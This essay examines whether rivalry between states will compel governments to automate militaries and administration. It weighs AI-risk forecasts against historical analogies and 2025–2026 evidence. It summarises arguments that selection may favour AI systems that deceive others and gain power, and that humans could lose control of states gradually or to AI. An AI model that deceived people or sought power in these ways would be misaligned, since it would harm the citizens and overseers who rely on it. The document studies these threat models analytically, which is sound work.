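*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies natural selection to AI systems. Natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and differs in success. AI systems vary, and developers copy and build on the ones that do well. Firms and armed forces under pressure from competitors will prefer systems that get results with less supervision. Over time, Hendrycks argues, the AIs that spread will tend to be those that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, even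 if nobody intended this.

This version avoids one difficulty of the older theories, which is that states die too rarely for selection among them to work quickly. An army can replace its software every few months. But the armies and firms do the selecting, so anyone making this argument still has to explain why they would choose systems that they supervise less. For armies, the explanation is again rivalry with other states. But an army that withdrew any system that exceeded its orders would be selecting for obedience.

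In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* (2017), the political theorist Samuel Bagg thinks selection probably operates on human practices, but that asking what a practice is an adaptation for is not much use unless one knows the selective pressures. Biologists can start from a short list, since animals must find food, avoid predators and reproduce. Governments have to survive coups, elections and budget crises as well as wars, and a practice that helps with one may hurt with another. Anyone who forecasts that "competitive" states will automate therefore needs to specify what those states are competing at.

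### States that need their citizens less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much more detailed forecast about states. They argue that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden takeover by machines. Their argument about states has five steps.

1. States serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
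2. AI can increasingly take over these roles.
3. Governments have strong incentives to let it.
4. A government that does so loses less by ignoring its citizens, who also lose much of their power to resist.
5. Countries that hold back may become weaker than those that do not, so restraint by a few countries will not stop the process.

Forecasts of automated states cite Tilly's 1990 book for the claim that dependence on citizens made states more inclusive and responsive. They use rentier states to show what happens when states depend little on their citizens. They also cite Paglayan's article on public schools, but it supports the claim less well because schools built to teach obedience were hardly a concession to citizens.

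Kulveit and colleagues then consider what citizens supply to the state. If AI does most of the work, most tax revenue will come from AI profits, and a government will have less reason to invest in its people's skills. Even a dictator now needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on the population they come from. Machines might not refuse, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. If AI drafts and interprets legislation, people may be unable to follow it without another AI's help.

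In Tilly's history, the people who supplied a ruler's money gained influence over him, as Venice's merchants did. If a government depended on the profits of a few AI companies, the owners of those companies might likewise gain the influence that other citizens lost. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy. They also think power could pass to the AI systems. Tilly's history offers no precedent for AI systems holding power, because people staffed every army and tax office in it.

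They list three incentives for governments to adopt AI. The first is geopolitical competition, because countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give AI more power. The second is administrative efficiency, because AI officials could work around the clock, handle far more information and cost less in the long run. The third is greater control, because AI systems, if the government can control them, do not take bribes, build up independent power or defy orders out of personal conviction.

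Of the three incentives to automate, only geopolitical competition would force a state to do so. A government with no foreign rivals would still want cheaper and more obedient officials. The wish for obedient officials resembles Tilly's state making and the Soviet planners' distrust of their own missile officers. A treaty between rival powers could therefore ease geopolitical competition and still leave each government with two good reasons to automate, cost and control. For the geopolitical incentive, Kulveit and colleagues cite recent writing on AI and strategy, not Hintze or Waltz.

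"Gradual Disempowerment" is not entirely consistent about what happens to those who resist pressure to reduce human involvement. Its summary predicts that such decision-makers will "eventually be displaced". This prediction covers firms as well as governments, and firms go bankrupt much more often than states die. On countries specifically, the paper claims only that the most powerful economies might end up in the states whose people have the least power. That outcome requires countries that abstain to lose influence, but they can remain independent.

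They also draw on the older selection argument through Dafoe, citing his 2015 article and *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which he wrote with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel and whose title uses the neorealists' term "anarchy". MacInnes and colleagues argue that a technology that seems beneficial can make people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

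Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments responded by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes. This would reverse the relationship that gave Tilly's taxpayers their bargaining power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) begin their account of competition between states with an argument similar to Waltz's. They write that states, with no central authority above them, rely on their own strength and compete out of necessity rather than a desire for dominance. The passage mentions the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power alarms its rivals, but not Waltz.

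Forecasts of automated states predict that AI will change what makes a state strong. Wealth and population used to matter most, but AI agents can do the work of a skilled labour force, so power will increasingly depend on how many advanced chips a country has. AI might also produce weapons that give one state a decisive advantage. The forecasts conclude that bringing AI carefully into military command is "increasingly essential" for military strength.

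But in their theory, fear restrains states as well as driving them. A state that built superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten its rivals whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it. Those rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none will dare to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

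History offers mixed support for deterring a rival's build-up by threatening attack or sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Poland went ahead with its reforms in 1791, and Russia invaded the following year. In neither case did the danger of attack deter the weaker state. Sabotage may be easier and less risky than invasion, but a government would still have to know what its rival was building and decide when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues list watching rival projects and defining thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

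Waltz's exception for states with secure nuclear forces complicates the argument that competition will force states to automate. It implies that a nuclear power could lag in AI and still survive, as long as its nuclear forces remain secure. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might end that security by exposing submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defence work.

Sabotage is also meant to deter only bids for dominance, so it would not slow the ordinary use of AI in military staffs and ministries. Hendrycks and colleagues favour adopting AI in the armed forces but want to preserve "meaningful human control" over command. They treat preserving it as a difficult task for governments, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that rivalry will force governments to give up command.

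### When racing defeats its purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) challenges the case for an American race to superintelligence. A state that hurries is more likely to lose control of its own system, so the race may not bring the security meant to justify it. Winning might not protect liberal democracy either, because a superintelligence would have to be accountable to democratic institutions, and this may be impossible. An American victory could therefore end in authoritarian rule, as a Chinese one could.

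Whether rivalry compels a state to race depends partly on how likely it is to lose control. In an invented example, two equal states each value mutual restraint at 100. Winning the race is worth 120 to a state, a rival's victory is worth 10, and a loss of control by anyone is worth 0. A state that races alone has a 30 per cent chance of losing control. If both race, haste raises the chance of a loss of control to 50 per cent, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. These are the average results for a state:

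| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 100 | 7 |
| **State races** | 84 | 32.5 |

Each state does better by doing what its rival does. With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 61 per cent likely to do the same. Better ways to verify the rival's actions could therefore remove the compulsion to race. But if a state racing alone had less than a one-in-six chance of losing control, it would do better to race whatever its rival did.

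This objection is much weaker against the gradual automation that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A ministry that replaces some of its clerks with AI runs little risk of an immediate catastrophe. The harm would come later and fall more on citizens than on the government that made the decision.

### The historical claims behind the forecasts

Each step of these forecasts needs a claim about history, even where the forecasters do not cite a historian for it.

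| Step in the forecast | Who relies on it | Historical claim it needs | Closest older argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives states that adopt it a large advantage | Dafoe; Kulveit and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues | New practices have decided conflicts between states | Tilly on the cost of war |
| Governments adopt AI because rivals do | Kulveit and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues | Threatened states copy successful rivals | Waltz on emulation; Milner and Solstad on technology |
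| States that hold back lose out | Dafoe; Kulveit and colleagues | States that fell behind often lost influence, territory or independence | Waltz on falling by the wayside |
| Armed forces need AI in command | Hendrycks and colleagues | Rivalry pushed earlier governments to automate command | None in Hintze, Tilly or Waltz; the Cold War is the nearest test |
| Governments also automate to cut costs and control officials | Kulveit and colleagues | Rulers changed their administrations for reasons at home | Tilly on state making |
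| States that need citizens less will respond to them less | Kulveit and colleagues | People gained rights because rulers depended on them, and can lose them when the dependence ends | Tilly on bargaining, cited directly |
| Fear of sabotage restrains bids for dominance | Hendrycks and colleagues | Threats have stopped states from seeking a decisive advantage | Waltz on nuclear deterrence |

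## Is the growth of bureaucracy a good guide to automation by AI?

Salaried officials once took over the administration of states from nobles and other local notables. If automation by AI resembles that change, history offers some guidance on how quickly automation will spread and who will be in control afterwards.

The best-known explanation of why bureaucracy spread is in Max Weber's *Bureaucracy* (1968 translation), which he wrote shortly before the First World War. He thought the decisive reason was its "purely technical superiority over any other form of organization". The main alternative was government by notables, gentlemen who ran public affairs part-time and often without pay. Salaried officials worked faster, knew the files and applied the same rules every time. They could even be cheaper, because the notables' delays and mistakes cost the public money. Weber compared the difference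 between bureaucracy and other forms of organization to the difference between machine production and handwork.

This supports the first step of the compulsion argument, that some practices give a state an advantage. But rivalry was only part of Weber's explanation. Standing armies and the taxes to pay for them had promoted most bureaucracies, though by his own day the demand for fast, predictable administration came mainly from capitalist firms. The advantage also varied in size. England was the slowest country to bureaucratize because its notables already governed it well. By the same reasoning, a government with capable officials has less to gain from AI than one whose officials are slow or corrupt.

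Weber considered a fully developed bureaucracy one of the hardest social structures to destroy. If trained officials stop working, nobody can quickly replace them, so even a conqueror keeps them on and changes only the men at the top. Bismarck had made his fellow ministers completely dependent on him, and was surprised when they carried on calmly after he resigned.

Officials' knowledge also gives them power over their rulers. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. But Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to give a group power, since slaves were indispensable to some ancient economies and had none. A state could likewise depend completely on AI without being ruled by the AI or the people who maintain it. To rule, they would also need to be able to withhold the work or change how it was done.

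### From officials to software designers

Automation continues much of what bureaucracy began by replacing personal judgement with procedure, letting a central office deal with far more people, and making the public depend on whoever runs the system. Researchers in the Netherlands followed this process inside government offices long before today's AI.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch student grants office changed. Its officials once judged each applicant individually and knew many of them. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

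Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, so the rules became more and more detailed. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks only typed in the forms, and nobody assessed an application personally unless the student objected. Later, students entered the information themselves.

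Discretion, the freedom to decide how a rule applies to a particular case, had moved to the people who designed the software. They had to decide for every student at once what a vague phrase in the law meant. In one instance, a court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into their program. A designer who misreads a rule can harm everyone who applies, not only the people whose files a single official handles.

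The change also had benefits. An official's prejudices no longer affected a student's grant, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research on similar agencies in which decisions complied with the law much better when software fully supported them. But rigid rules can be unfair. Until 1990 a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if a driver showed that a road sign had been missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system that replaced individual judgement.

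These findings apply to agencies that make huge numbers of similar decisions under if-then rules. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Newer AI systems can read a letter and weigh unusual circumstances, so they could bring back individual judgement without human officials. It would then be harder to say whose judgement it was, because developers train such systems on examples instead of writing out each rule they apply.

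### Where the comparison breaks down

Bureaucracy increased the number of people a ruler needed, as when Britain's excise service grew, but automation can reduce it. In the Dutch agencies, hundreds of case manager jobs disappeared. The remaining jobs were mainly in designing and managing the systems and in answering questions and objections.

Officials can refuse an order, leak it to the press or go on strike. Weber thought open refusal was rare, because most officials lived on their salaries and rulers could always find replacements. The exceptions were men with property or high social standing, such as the Prussian officials who helped vote down William II's canal bill in 1899. Human officials may therefore be a weaker check on rulers than people assume when comparing them with obedient machines. But quiet obstruction, of the kind that defeated Frederick's decrees, takes much less courage,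 and thousands of people can do it at once. AI systems may also refuse an instruction, but when they do so because of their training, the developer has set the limit.

Bureaucracy took generations to spread. A ruler had to find trained staff and overcome the owners of the old offices, and Weber thought no bureaucracy could last without a steady income, normally from taxes. A government can copy software in minutes, but changing the laws, records and habits around it takes much longer. The Dutch grants office took about thirty years to go from its first computers to a system that handled routine cases without officials.

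Ownership may be the most important difference. As bureaucracy grew, rulers took possession of the means of administration. Officials no longer owned their posts, and soldiers no longer brought their own equipment. With AI, a ministry may instead rent a system that a private firm owns and the ministry's staff cannot fully inspect. Weber believed that only private businesses, in their own field, knew more than the state's officials, because a miscalculation could ruin them. He added that secrets were safer in a firm's books than in government files. A ministry that rents its AI faces the same disadvantage within its own administration.

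### Soldiers for hire

Early modern rulers often relied on private suppliers even for their armies. Between about 1560 and 1660, contractors raised whole regiments on their own credit, then fed and armed them through networks of merchants. They recovered their costs by force if necessary, even on the territory of the ruler who employed them.

Parrott argues in *The Business of War* that armies recruited and run entirely by the state are the anomaly, confined to roughly 1760–1960, although historians have usually treated military contracting as a dead end on the way to the modern state. He criticizes nineteenth-century German historians for drawing from Prussia's rise the crude lesson that states must modernize or die. He also denies that contractors' gains had to come at the state's expense, since contractors gave governments a reach that no administration of the time could have achieved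 alone. If he is right, rivalry forced rulers to find soldiers but for a long time did not force them to build a military bureaucracy. This weakens the bellicist theory, though war may still have led rulers to build the tax offices that paid the contractors.

In return for this help, the rulers conceded a good deal of control over their forces, David Parrott said in a Cambridge University Press interview, *David Parrott on 'The Business of War'* (2012). The general Albrecht von Wallenstein went furthest, raising a huge army for the emperor Ferdinand II and sharing the work of taxation with the state. In 1634 Ferdinand, who suspected Wallenstein of treason, won over some of his officers, and they killed him. Ferdinand could do this because the army was made up of people who could change sides. A government that fell out with its AI supplier could perhaps seize the computers or hire the engineers,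 but it could not persuade the software to change sides.

Military contracting suggests that control over AI would be shared, and that suppliers would have the most influence over governments that lacked the money or skill to replace them. In the Cambridge University Press interview, Parrott said that modern states may hire military contractors more to manage their budgets and avoid scrutiny than to gain efficiency, which suggests a reason for outsourcing that has little to do with rivalry. Contractors now supply, house and transport Western troops, but he noted that only people in the state's direct service have formal authority to use its military force. Governments could apply a similar rule to AI, though it would matter less if their officers could not work without the supplier's system.

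### Why rulers gave up tax farming

A tax farmer paid the ruler a fixed sum for the right to collect a tax and kept whatever else he collected. The ruler got a predictable income, often in advance, without having to know what the tax yielded. Weber explained that rulers turned to fixed payments because officials who were supposed to hand over any surplus were tempted to keep it.

The same problem helps explain when a ruler would stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tax brings in 130 a year and costs 15 to collect. The farmer pays the king 100 and keeps a profit of 15. If the king employs his own collectors at the same cost, but loses an amount *L* to theft and laziness, he receives

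130 − 15 − *L* = 115 − *L*

The king gains by dismissing the tax farmer only if *L* is less than 15. Written records, surprise inspections and trained staff all reduce *L*, so a king who can supervise his officials has good reason to collect the tax himself. England stopped farming its customs in 1671 and its excise in 1683. France kept its company of tax farmers until the Revolution, partly because the crown relied heavily on their loans.

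If AI follows this precedent, a government will take over AI systems from their supplier once it can judge their work, unless it has come to depend on the supplier in some other way. But kings could learn over time what a tax ought to yield. If AI systems become more complex faster than ministries learn to assess them, the supplier's advantage in knowledge could grow, and the state might never find it worthwhile to take over.

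### Electricity

AI is often compared to electricity because both have many uses. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, studied how electricity changed armed forces. The changes took decades and came from searchlights, telephones, radio, gun controls and more productive factories, not from the electric rays that writers in the 1890s imagined would destroy whole armies. American manufacturing did not electrify quickly until the 1920s, about forty years after the dynamo and the light bulb.

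Armed forces depended on civilian industry for equipment and people. Before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, when civilians with similar skills could earn about $100. The army preferred direct current for its coastal forts but eventually switched to alternating current because civilian power companies used it. Russia's submarines came close to Britain's, but its weak electrical industry left its army far behind in communications. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans could listen to Russian marching orders, and they took about 100,000 prisoners.

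If AI follows this precedent, it would favour states with a broad civilian industry and many ordinary engineers, and the armed forces would have to accept commercial standards. AI might also shift authority within the armed forces. Senior American naval officers resisted radio because it threatened their independence aboard ship, and the navy took about 15 years to adopt it fully.

Electricity is a poor guide to who would control an automated state, however, because it never made decisions. A power company could cut off a ministry's supply, but it could not change the orders the ministry sent by telegraph. The supplier of an AI system may be able to influence the ministry's decisions. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that autonomy sets some AI systems apart.

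They also estimated that, if AI followed electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That now looks too slow, because armies already have the computers and networks AI runs on, whereas electricity needed generators and wires, and because AI has improved very quickly since 2023. But Ding and Dafoe are right that armies don't necessarily adopt a technology quickly just because it improves quickly, as the navy's radios show.

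### The state as an artificial agent

Runciman (2023) argues in *The Handover* that people handed much of their power to artificial agents long before AI, when they built modern states and corporations. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which calls the state an "artificial man" and compares it to a watch. For Hobbes, the state's advantage was that it could act on a scale no individual could match, even under a foolish king. He did not think it was cleverer than its members, since he believed that crowds and parliaments were often stupider.

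Runciman adds that modern states can be copied, like machines, which is how places as different as Denmark and South Korea can both prosper. He calls the resulting rise in wealth and life expectancy the "First Singularity", after the term some futurists use for a coming transformation by AI. He expects states and corporations to compete for control of AI, but fears that they might instead cooperate with AI and leave people out. According to Kirkus Reviews, he thinks AI systems are unlikely to take control without help from already powerful governments and corporations.

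This usefully corrects the idea that citizens are fully in control now and would lose that control only to machines. But states and corporations have so far been made of people, and Runciman recognizes that AI may change this. Frederick's officials and Wallenstein's officers could obstruct or abandon their masters because they were people. An automated state might still be an artificial agent in Runciman's sense, but it would have fewer people in it who could do the same. The benefits of the first handover are therefore weak evidence that a second would go as well.

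### One tax bill, three collectors

Suppose a baker's records do not show how much of her flour went into bread for sale and how much fed her family. Somebody has to estimate her income before the state can tax her.

A tax farmer's agent would probably guess high, because his employer keeps the extra money. The tax farmer can refuse to renew his lease if collecting the tax is no longer profitable, but that doesn't help the baker. She can complain to the king's courts, and the king can blame the tax farmer.

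A salaried official earns the same however much the baker owes. He applies written rules, but he can visit the bakery and accept a sensible explanation. He can also refuse an unlawful instruction, at some risk to his career. His superior can read the file and correct his mistakes, and the baker can appeal.

Automation has reduced the role of officials in Dutch income tax. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million returns submitted each year. The software sent the rest to officials under rules for detecting possible fraud, so it also determined whose returns a person would examine. Officials with discretion still did part of the work on small businesses, such as bakeries, but their share was shrinking.

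This was conventional software that followed fixed rules, yet its mistakes were already hard to trace and correct. Programmers had added to the system for so many years that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of it. Other agencies used the income figure to calculate benefits, so one error could spread to several offices. When an agency withdrew a decision, it sometimes could not delete the old entry and could only attach a note marking it as wrong.

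| | Tax farmer | Salaried official | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides the bill?** | The farmer's agent | The official, under written rules | The system, as its designers built or trained it |
| **Who can refuse?** | The farmer, when his lease ends | The official, at some risk to his career | The supplier, or staff with authority to overrule the system |
| **Who answers for errors?** | The farmer, if the courts will hear the case | The official and his superiors | Ministers and senior managers, who may be unable to find the cause |

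As Zouridis and colleagues point out, automation leaves formal authority with ministers and top managers, so they can still be held responsible. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases after software had selected them for checks. But many of the families had fallen into debt years earlier. The baker would be better protected by an official with the authority to overrule the system and enough time to look at her case, though paying such officials would use up some of the savings from automation.

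## Is rivalry what drives governments to automate now?

Governments are already using AI in military headquarters, tax offices and benefit agencies, so the forecasts can be tested against what governments do now. If rivalry is the cause, a government should adopt AI soon after a rival does, and soonest in areas where falling behind could lose it a war. A government that turns to AI because it has cut a quarter of its tax staff would probably do so even without rivals.

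### The American armed forces

In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. One project would build AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it.

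But the memo names no rival country and no foreign system for the United States to match, although a classified annex may. Hegseth wrote that the country should build on its existing lead, and that innovation by American companies was driving the race. He also addressed domestic disputes, ruling out models with "ideological" tuning and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses.

In June, President Trump blamed rivals more directly in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wrote, without giving examples, that competitors had kept deploying autonomous military technology with little regard for human oversight while bureaucracy slowed the United States down.

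AI was part of ordinary American operations by March, when Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that displays a battlefield on a digital map. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* counts more than 13,000 targets struck in the war with Iran by 9 April, 1,000 of them on the first day, with a system designed to cut targeting decisions from days to seconds. American forces were using AI to fight a weaker enemy faster. They were not trying to catch up with Iran, which was hardly ahead of the United States in military AI.

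A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If an officer needs an hour to check a target properly, 125 officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all. The American military could easily find that many, so a fast campaign does not in itself force a government to stop checking targets. Commanders may still assign too few people, or those people may approve whatever the screen shows. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

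The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the earlier policy put most proposals through a demanding senior review but did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Under the interpretation in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States does not currently authorize fully autonomous weapons for offensive use.

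In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that moves a little further toward automation. A person had previously started every step in the process, but under the new doctrine AI could start some of them while a person supervises, according to Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which relays a Bloomberg report on internal documents. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of the press reports by the Russian state agency Sputnik, adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI might require fully autonomous systems. If the summary is accurate, rivalry is a reason for full autonomy, a step the Pentagon has not yet taken.

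The clearest American case of emulation concerns organization. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the services. He presented it as a lesson from Ukraine, as Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports. Ukraine had created a separate drone branch in 2024, and Russia announced its own in 2025. This is much faster than the spread of the Prussian general staff, but the United States was learning from a country it had armed as well as from a rival. The new command also needs legislation. A later memo, described by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets a target of October 2027 and notes that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. (The team preparing the command is called Project Agincourt,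 after the victory of the English longbowmen. France won that war.)

### China

Chinese military writers call the coming form of war "intelligentized", meaning that AI will be used throughout its weapons, intelligence and command. China's 2019 defence white paper said such warfare was on the horizon. Much of the writing responds to American plans. The analyst Elsa Kania showed in 2017 that Chinese strategists were following the Pentagon's work on AI closely, and that some expected combat to become too fast for human minds. American officials also cite Chinese progress, so each government gives the other a reason to adopt military AI faster.

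China's leaders also have reasons other than rivalry to automate. Writers in military newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make a decision, and the army has not fought a major war since 1979. Software that recommends decisions could help inexperienced commanders. But the army answers to the Communist Party, and political commissars share authority with unit commanders. A machine cannot plot against the Party as a general might, but it could start a fight that the leaders did not want. Many Chinese writers therefore insist that people must make the final decision. Their articles are good evidence of what officers worry about, but weaker evidence of what the army has delegated to machines.

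### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine puts direct pressure on both sides to automate. Both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that loses the link near its target usually misses. One remedy is software that steers the drone for the last part of its flight, after the pilot has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that such software had raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

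If each drone has a chance *p* of hitting, an army needs 1/*p* drones for each hit on average. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent therefore cuts the average from about 6.7 drones to 1.3. An army short of drones and pilots would find it hard to ignore even a smaller improvement than the one in Bondar's figures.

This software steers the drone, but a person still chooses the target. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio signal. Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds, chooses and attacks targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed it in February 2025.

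Even here, the armies had an alternative to automation. In 2024 Russian units began to use drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which electronic warfare cannot jam, and Ukraine soon made its own. The fibre keeps a pilot in control, though it can snag and it limits the drone's range. Armies also have a selfish reason to be cautious about letting drones choose targets, since a drone that mistakes their own vehicles for the enemy's could attack them.

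### Promises to keep people in charge

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by doing so, because neither government had announced any plan to automate that decision.

The agreement reported two years later is broader and vaguer. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). A strike by one drone may not count as a major action. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen,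 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents had also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), which might help them explain an accident to each other but does not limit any weapon.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three. The Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and still disagree about how to define them. The main group of government experts works by consensus, so one country can block its text.

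American law could become stricter than any of these pledges. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The department's testing office would be responsible for checking such systems, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

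| Commitment | Does it bind? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| US–Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Politically only | No |
| Trump–Xi agreement, November 2026 | Politically at most | No |
| US directive on autonomy in weapons | Yes, within the department, until its leaders change it | Partly, through Congress |
| Senate draft, June 2026 | Only if it becomes law | Partly, through Congress |
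| UN General Assembly resolutions | No | No |
| Existing laws of war | Yes | Sometimes, after an attack |

Human control is hard to verify because it can depend on how an army chooses to use a weapon. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. A foreign inspector could take one of these drones apart without learning whether its owner would keep that rule in a war. Each government therefore has to plan for a rival that might suddenly drop the rule.

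Yet armies have long held back without such checks. Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. More than thirty years later, governments still run many capable systems with more human control than the technology needs.

### Tax, benefits and regulation

Governments emphasize rivalry less when they discuss civil administration. When the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched an AI plan in January 2025, he spoke of winning a global race, mainly for investment and industry. The argument for public services was about money, with the government estimating that full use of digital technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year.

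The measured results are more modest. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence in its own trial that the time saved had made the department more productive. Both findings can be true because people can finish a memo sooner without the department deciding more cases.

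Britain's benefits department uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments, and officials make the final decision. The department's own analysis, released in 2024, found that the system treated people differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that ministers had dropped at least half a dozen other AI prototypes for the welfare system. Officials had found it hard to make such systems reliable and use them widely.

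In the United States, staff cuts came before the plan to use AI in tax collection. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first months of 2025. That May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that better technology and the AI boom would help the agency keep collecting revenue. Erin Collins, who represents taxpayers' interests within the agency, warned that the cuts put the next filing season at risk.

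The Trump administration also used AI to look for regulations to abolish. In July 2025 the Washington Post described a plan by the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, to use an AI tool to eliminate about half of some 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had already tried the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations, and an employee there said it had misread the law several times. The administration wanted fewer rules whatever other countries did, and AI looked like a way to avoid the slow work of reading them.

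Albania's stated motive was to control corrupt officials. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that it would keep corruption out of public tenders. The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so the change formally strengthened him as well as the AI system. That December a court placed the head of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging. Albania also hopes to join the European Union, which expects candidates to reduce corruption. This pressure comes from abroad, but Albania would not risk conquest by ignoring it.

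### Can officials' reasons be trusted?

Officials may talk about rivals to win budgets. The Nation (2026) argues that Hegseth's strategy repeats an old American myth that equates advanced technology with security, and weakens checks on contractors' work and prices. Conversely, a government that fears a rival may describe a military programme as routine modernization. Officials may also give administrative and security reasons together. When the Pentagon began testing AI to manage classified information, it issued a memo that blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" and called them a danger to its mission (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

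What governments give up to get AI is better evidence of why they want it than what they say about it. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, partly over the model's use in fully autonomous weapons. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz connect this order with the dispute in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A government that wanted only the best models as fast as possible might have accepted the limits. Trump in effect argues that no company should be able to disable a system that soldiers depend on in war. That is a sound military argument, but it also concerns who holds power at home, and the dispute does not show how much each concern mattered.

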